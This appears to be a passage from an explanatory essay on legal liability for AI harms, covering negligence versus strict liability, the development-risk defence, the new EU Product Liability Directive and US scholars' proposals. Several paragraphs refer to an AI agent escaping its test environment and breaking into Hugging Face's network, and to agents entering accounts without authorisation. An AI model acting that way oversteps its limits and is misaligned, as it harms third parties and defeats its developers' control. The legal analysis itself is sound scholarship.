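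Judge Richard Posner rejected the strict liability claim for a federal appeals court. The chemical leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car's outlet properly, not because it had corroded the tank or was prone to leak by its nature. Posner reasoned that where care can prevent accidents, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make people careful. Strict liability is useful when care is not enough, because it gives people a reason to move a dangerous activity elsewhere or do less of it. Shippers could not easily send such chemicals around the cities, because the main railway lines meet there and a detour could mean a longer journey on worse track.

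Posner's test is sensible in theory but can be hard on victims. Several companies had handled the tank car, and the yard's owner would have had to prove which of them had been careless. After a thorough investigation, almost any accident looks preventable. If a court refuses strict liability for that reason, the victim has to identify who was careless and what they did wrong.

### The development-risk defence

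Since 1985, European law has required producers to pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. But in most countries a producer can use the development-risk defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

This is harder to prove than it sounds. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge that existed, provided it was accessible, regardless of what the particular producer knew or what its industry usually did. The Advocate General, who advises the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal, where a European producer could hardly be expected to find it. The example is somewhat less convincing now that a company can have software search and translate foreign journals cheaply.

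The anaesthetist in *Roe* was not liable because competent anaesthetists did not know about the invisible cracks. A producer cannot rely on other producers' ignorance, and it has to prove the defence itself.

The defence also failed in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify it. The judge held that a producer cannot use the defence for a known risk, even if nobody could have found the defect in a particular bag.

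An AI developer who knows that its models occasionally behave badly may face the same argument. It could not have predicted which conversation would go wrong, but the hospital was equally unable to predict which bag was infected. The developer's best reply is that "infected with a virus" describes a specific defect, while "behaves badly" could describe almost anything. If a court accepted a description that vague, no developer could use the defence.

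American courts have disagreed about whether to allow such a defence. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have known about the danger when they sold their products. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defence, even if the claim was true. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries among their customers, that liability encourages them to invest in safety research, and that a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades ago would be expensive and confusing.

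The same court largely retreated from *Beshada* two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984). An antibiotic that Carol Ann Feldman took as a small child had permanently turned her teeth grey. The court held that a drug company has to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about, and it limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. But it expected the company to have an expert's knowledge of its product, and made the company prove that information about the danger had not been available. A manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale may have to warn people then.

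The argument about research in *Beshada* is the most relevant to AI. Liability can give a company a reason to discover a danger sooner, even though it cannot make the company guard against a danger that nobody has discovered. But the company in *Beshada* would have had to pay for the injuries in any case, so if it thought research would find nothing, it might have preferred to save its money for lawsuits. Under *Feldman*, a company has a more direct reason to search thoroughly, because the results can help prove its defence.

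American law has since moved mostly toward *Feldman*. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that strict liability fits cases where one item differs from its blueprint, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. When the blueprint itself is dangerous, most courts now compare the design's risks with its benefits, and they judge warnings by what was reasonable. A model that misbehaves usually does so in every copy, so an American court would probably treat this as a design problem. A plaintiff who sues under product liability may therefore end up arguing much the same issues as in a negligence case.

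### The European Union's new product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German version covers apps and AI systems.

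An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must also consider whether the product can keep learning after its release.

A defect and its causal link to the harm are difficult to prove when the program's developer holds all the test records. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the harm. It also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can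 try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after it sold the product. A software company cannot do so if the defect came from a faulty update, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required, while the product was still under its control. A company that can still send updates counts as having control.

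The development-risk defence also depends on knowledge throughout the period of control. A developer that releases a model in 2027 and can still update it in 2029 therefore probably has to account for what researchers learned in between. This is stricter than a rule that considers only knowledge on the day of sale, but it seems fair for a product that the developer can repair remotely. The developer also cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

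Only individuals can claim under the Directive, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI even if it had already applied. Individuals can claim only for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A model that a company is still testing may also fall outside the Directive, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

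Some members of the European Parliament want a separate law on AI liability. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replies that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies do, and gives people harmed by a model no general right to compensation.

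Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, described the position in late summer:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
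| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). In Sweden a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the new rules would not start until 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not normally let one private party sue another until the state has passed its own law, so people injured by software in a country that is late to pass one may have to rely on the older national rules in the meantime.

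States can also drop the development-risk defence. They may keep existing exceptions to it, and may add new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. A state could in principle exclude it for certain AI systems. The same unforeseeable failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

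### Proposals for strict liability for AI

Some American scholars think courts could apply strict liability to advanced AI without a new law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI with blasting. Debris sometimes lands in the wrong place however careful the crew is, and AI developers admit that their safeguards are also imperfect. He thinks that if some risk to other people's computers will always remain, developers should pay for the harm when it happens. Juries would also no longer have to study cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

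The OpenAI breach is a rather poor example, though Porcaro calls it a perfect one. He himself notes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If more care would have prevented the breach, it is a case for negligence on Posner's reasoning. A better example would be a model that got out of an environment as secure as any expert could have made it.

*Your AI Breaks It?* makes a similar comparison with dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger. Weil argues that training the most advanced models clearly meets the *Restatement*'s condition that an activity not be in common usage, because it takes enormous computing power. He expects people to dispute whether it meets the other condition, that the activity creates a highly significant risk even with reasonable care.

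Ramakrishnan sees two more obstacles to strict liability. As more developers build models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to call the activity uncommon. Courts have also generally refused to hold people strictly liable for selling dangerous things, as opposed to using them. A gun shop, for example, is not strictly liable for a customer's crime. This second objection is strong when a customer misuses a model. It is much weaker when an agent escapes during the developer's own test, because the developer is then using the dangerous thing, as a blasting crew uses dynamite, rather than selling it.

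Legislatures could avoid these difficulties by passing a statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The bill would make developers strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10^26 operations causes catastrophic harm, which means any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

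- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Under one bill, developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly. However, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let other people run and modify it, would be strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from later uses, and only for five years. The bill apparently includes this foreseeability limit because a published model can end up in almost anything.

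The threshold would leave most accidents to existing law. Families might have to prove negligence after an accident with 99 victims, but would not have to after one with 100. But a developer cannot know in advance whether an accident will reach the threshold, so the bill could encourage care against smaller accidents too. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might cover more of these cases.

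### Incentives and benefits to other people

Weil thinks negligence law has a gap that strict liability would fill. Courts ask whether the defendant should have taken another precaution, but tend not to ask whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. Ramakrishnan gives the standard example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the shop because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would call a careful driver negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any accident on the way, and so would take the long route only if the view was worth the risk. Similarly, an AI developer could take every known precaution and still release a model it should have withheld.

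Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that releasing an AI model with a large remaining risk was negligent, even if nobody could predict exactly what the model would do.

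This is a good answer when the developer knew, or should have known, that a large risk remained. It gives nothing to the victim of a truly unavoidable surprise, because a reasonable developer would have judged the risk small enough to accept. Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence therefore relies partly on the claim that such surprises are rare. That claim may well be right for AI, since developers have plenty of evidence that their models do unexpected things.

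In those cases, strict liability could still encourage a developer to release a system in stages or test it for longer, although it could not prompt a precaution that nobody had thought of. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he wants companies that are unsure about a system to consider waiting six months for better tools.

The main argument against strict liability is that a developer cannot charge for all the benefits its product brings. Suppose a medical model would bring $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would earn $20 million, and would cause $30 million in unavoidable harm. Releasing it would bring society a net gain of $70 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it. Under negligence, the developer would release the model and earn $20 million,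 but the people harmed would get no compensation.

Weil answers that developers should pay for the harm and governments should subsidise the benefits separately, through measures such as grants or tax credits. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could do this precisely enough. For example, a developer might be deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Even with a large general subsidy, a helpful answer would be more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a refusal would, so the developer would still make the model refuse too often.

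He is persuasive about medical advice and other information that many people use well and a few use badly. His argument is less convincing for an agent that breaks into a stranger's network, because nobody needs the break-in to get the agent's benefits. Making the developer pay could still discourage some useful testing, but not useful answers.

Negligence also raises a question of fairness, because the people whom the medical model harms bear their own losses while everyone else benefits. The law review article *Just Strict Liability* warns that once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they can favour certain activities by applying a lenient negligence rule, which works like a subsidy. If the public wants to subsidise AI, it could raise the money from taxpayers instead of leaving the losses with the few people who are harmed.

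### Insurance and insolvency

A developer can usually spread a loss better than the victim can. A company with 100 million customers could cover a $50 million loss by charging each of them 50 cents, whereas the same loss might ruin a hospital. But the developer has to price the risk in advance, and Ramakrishnan points out that a general-purpose model has a vast range of possible uses and misuses. Courts have refused to make component makers liable for other companies' products partly because nobody could insure against so many unknown hazards.

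A hospital could insure itself instead, since it knows how much a week without computers would cost. But it knows very little about the model that might attack it, and its insurance would give the developer no reason to be careful. Insurance for the developer seems more useful if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one and charge the dangerous one more.

Some disasters would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability then gives worse incentives than negligence, and he illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety regimes. It can lose no more than its assets, so its expected liability is the chance of a disaster multiplied by $5 billion:

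| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected liability | Developer's total | Expected damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic regime costs the developer least but is by far the worst for everyone else. If a court in a negligence case would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer could pay $50 million instead of $60 million and owe nothing after a disaster. A negligence rule therefore produces more care here, as Ramakrishnan argues.

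However, Learned Hand's formula requires the comprehensive regime, because moving to it from the advanced one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected damage. If the court insists on the comprehensive regime, the developer compares $200 million with $60 million and goes back to the basic one. On these figures, a negligence rule improves matters only if the court asks for less care than it should. Ramakrishnan does acknowledge that the incentive depends on how the court sets the standard.

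Compulsory insurance could help under strict liability. In the 2024 interview, Weil put the largest available policies at about $10 billion. If the developer had to buy one at a price that matched its risk, its total exposure would rise from $5 billion to $15 billion. The basic regime would then cost it $160 million, the advanced one $125 million and the comprehensive one $215 million, so it would choose the advanced regime. Victims would also have $15 billion to share instead of $5 billion. But insurers would need to judge the risk accurately, which they failed to do with ransomware.

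For disasters too large to insure, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In one of his examples, a system has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, a figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is about $81 billion. If the system was likely to cause ten lesser accidents that victims could sue over, the punitive damages for each would be about $8.1 billion.

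A developer would then have a reason to take the largest risks seriously before they cause a disaster that no court would survive. But under current law a plaintiff must show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. Experts also disagree enormously about the chance of extinction, and nearly all of the $81 billion comes from one guess at that chance. Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough if juries are not biased in one direction. But after an alarming accident, hindsight bias would probably push most juries the same way.

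### Losses of money alone

Strict liability would not help many victims of hacking unless the law extended it to more kinds of loss. Section 20 applies only to physical harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for injuries and property damage, though he thinks they could stretch it to cover data theft and financial losses. They might find this easier if an attack also put people in physical danger, for example by shutting down a hospital's equipment.

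Ramakrishnan would extend negligence instead. He thinks a developer should owe a duty of care over economic or emotional harm if its model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A bank customer could then sue a careless developer whose agent emptied the customer's account. The customer would still lose the case if the developer had been careful, whereas under Porcaro's proposal the developer would pay either way.

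Both proposals raise the usual worry about almost unlimited liability. Courts could address this by allowing claims only from people whose accounts or systems the agent entered. Hugging Face could then claim the cost of investigating and repairing its network, but its customers could not claim for work they lost while the site was slow.
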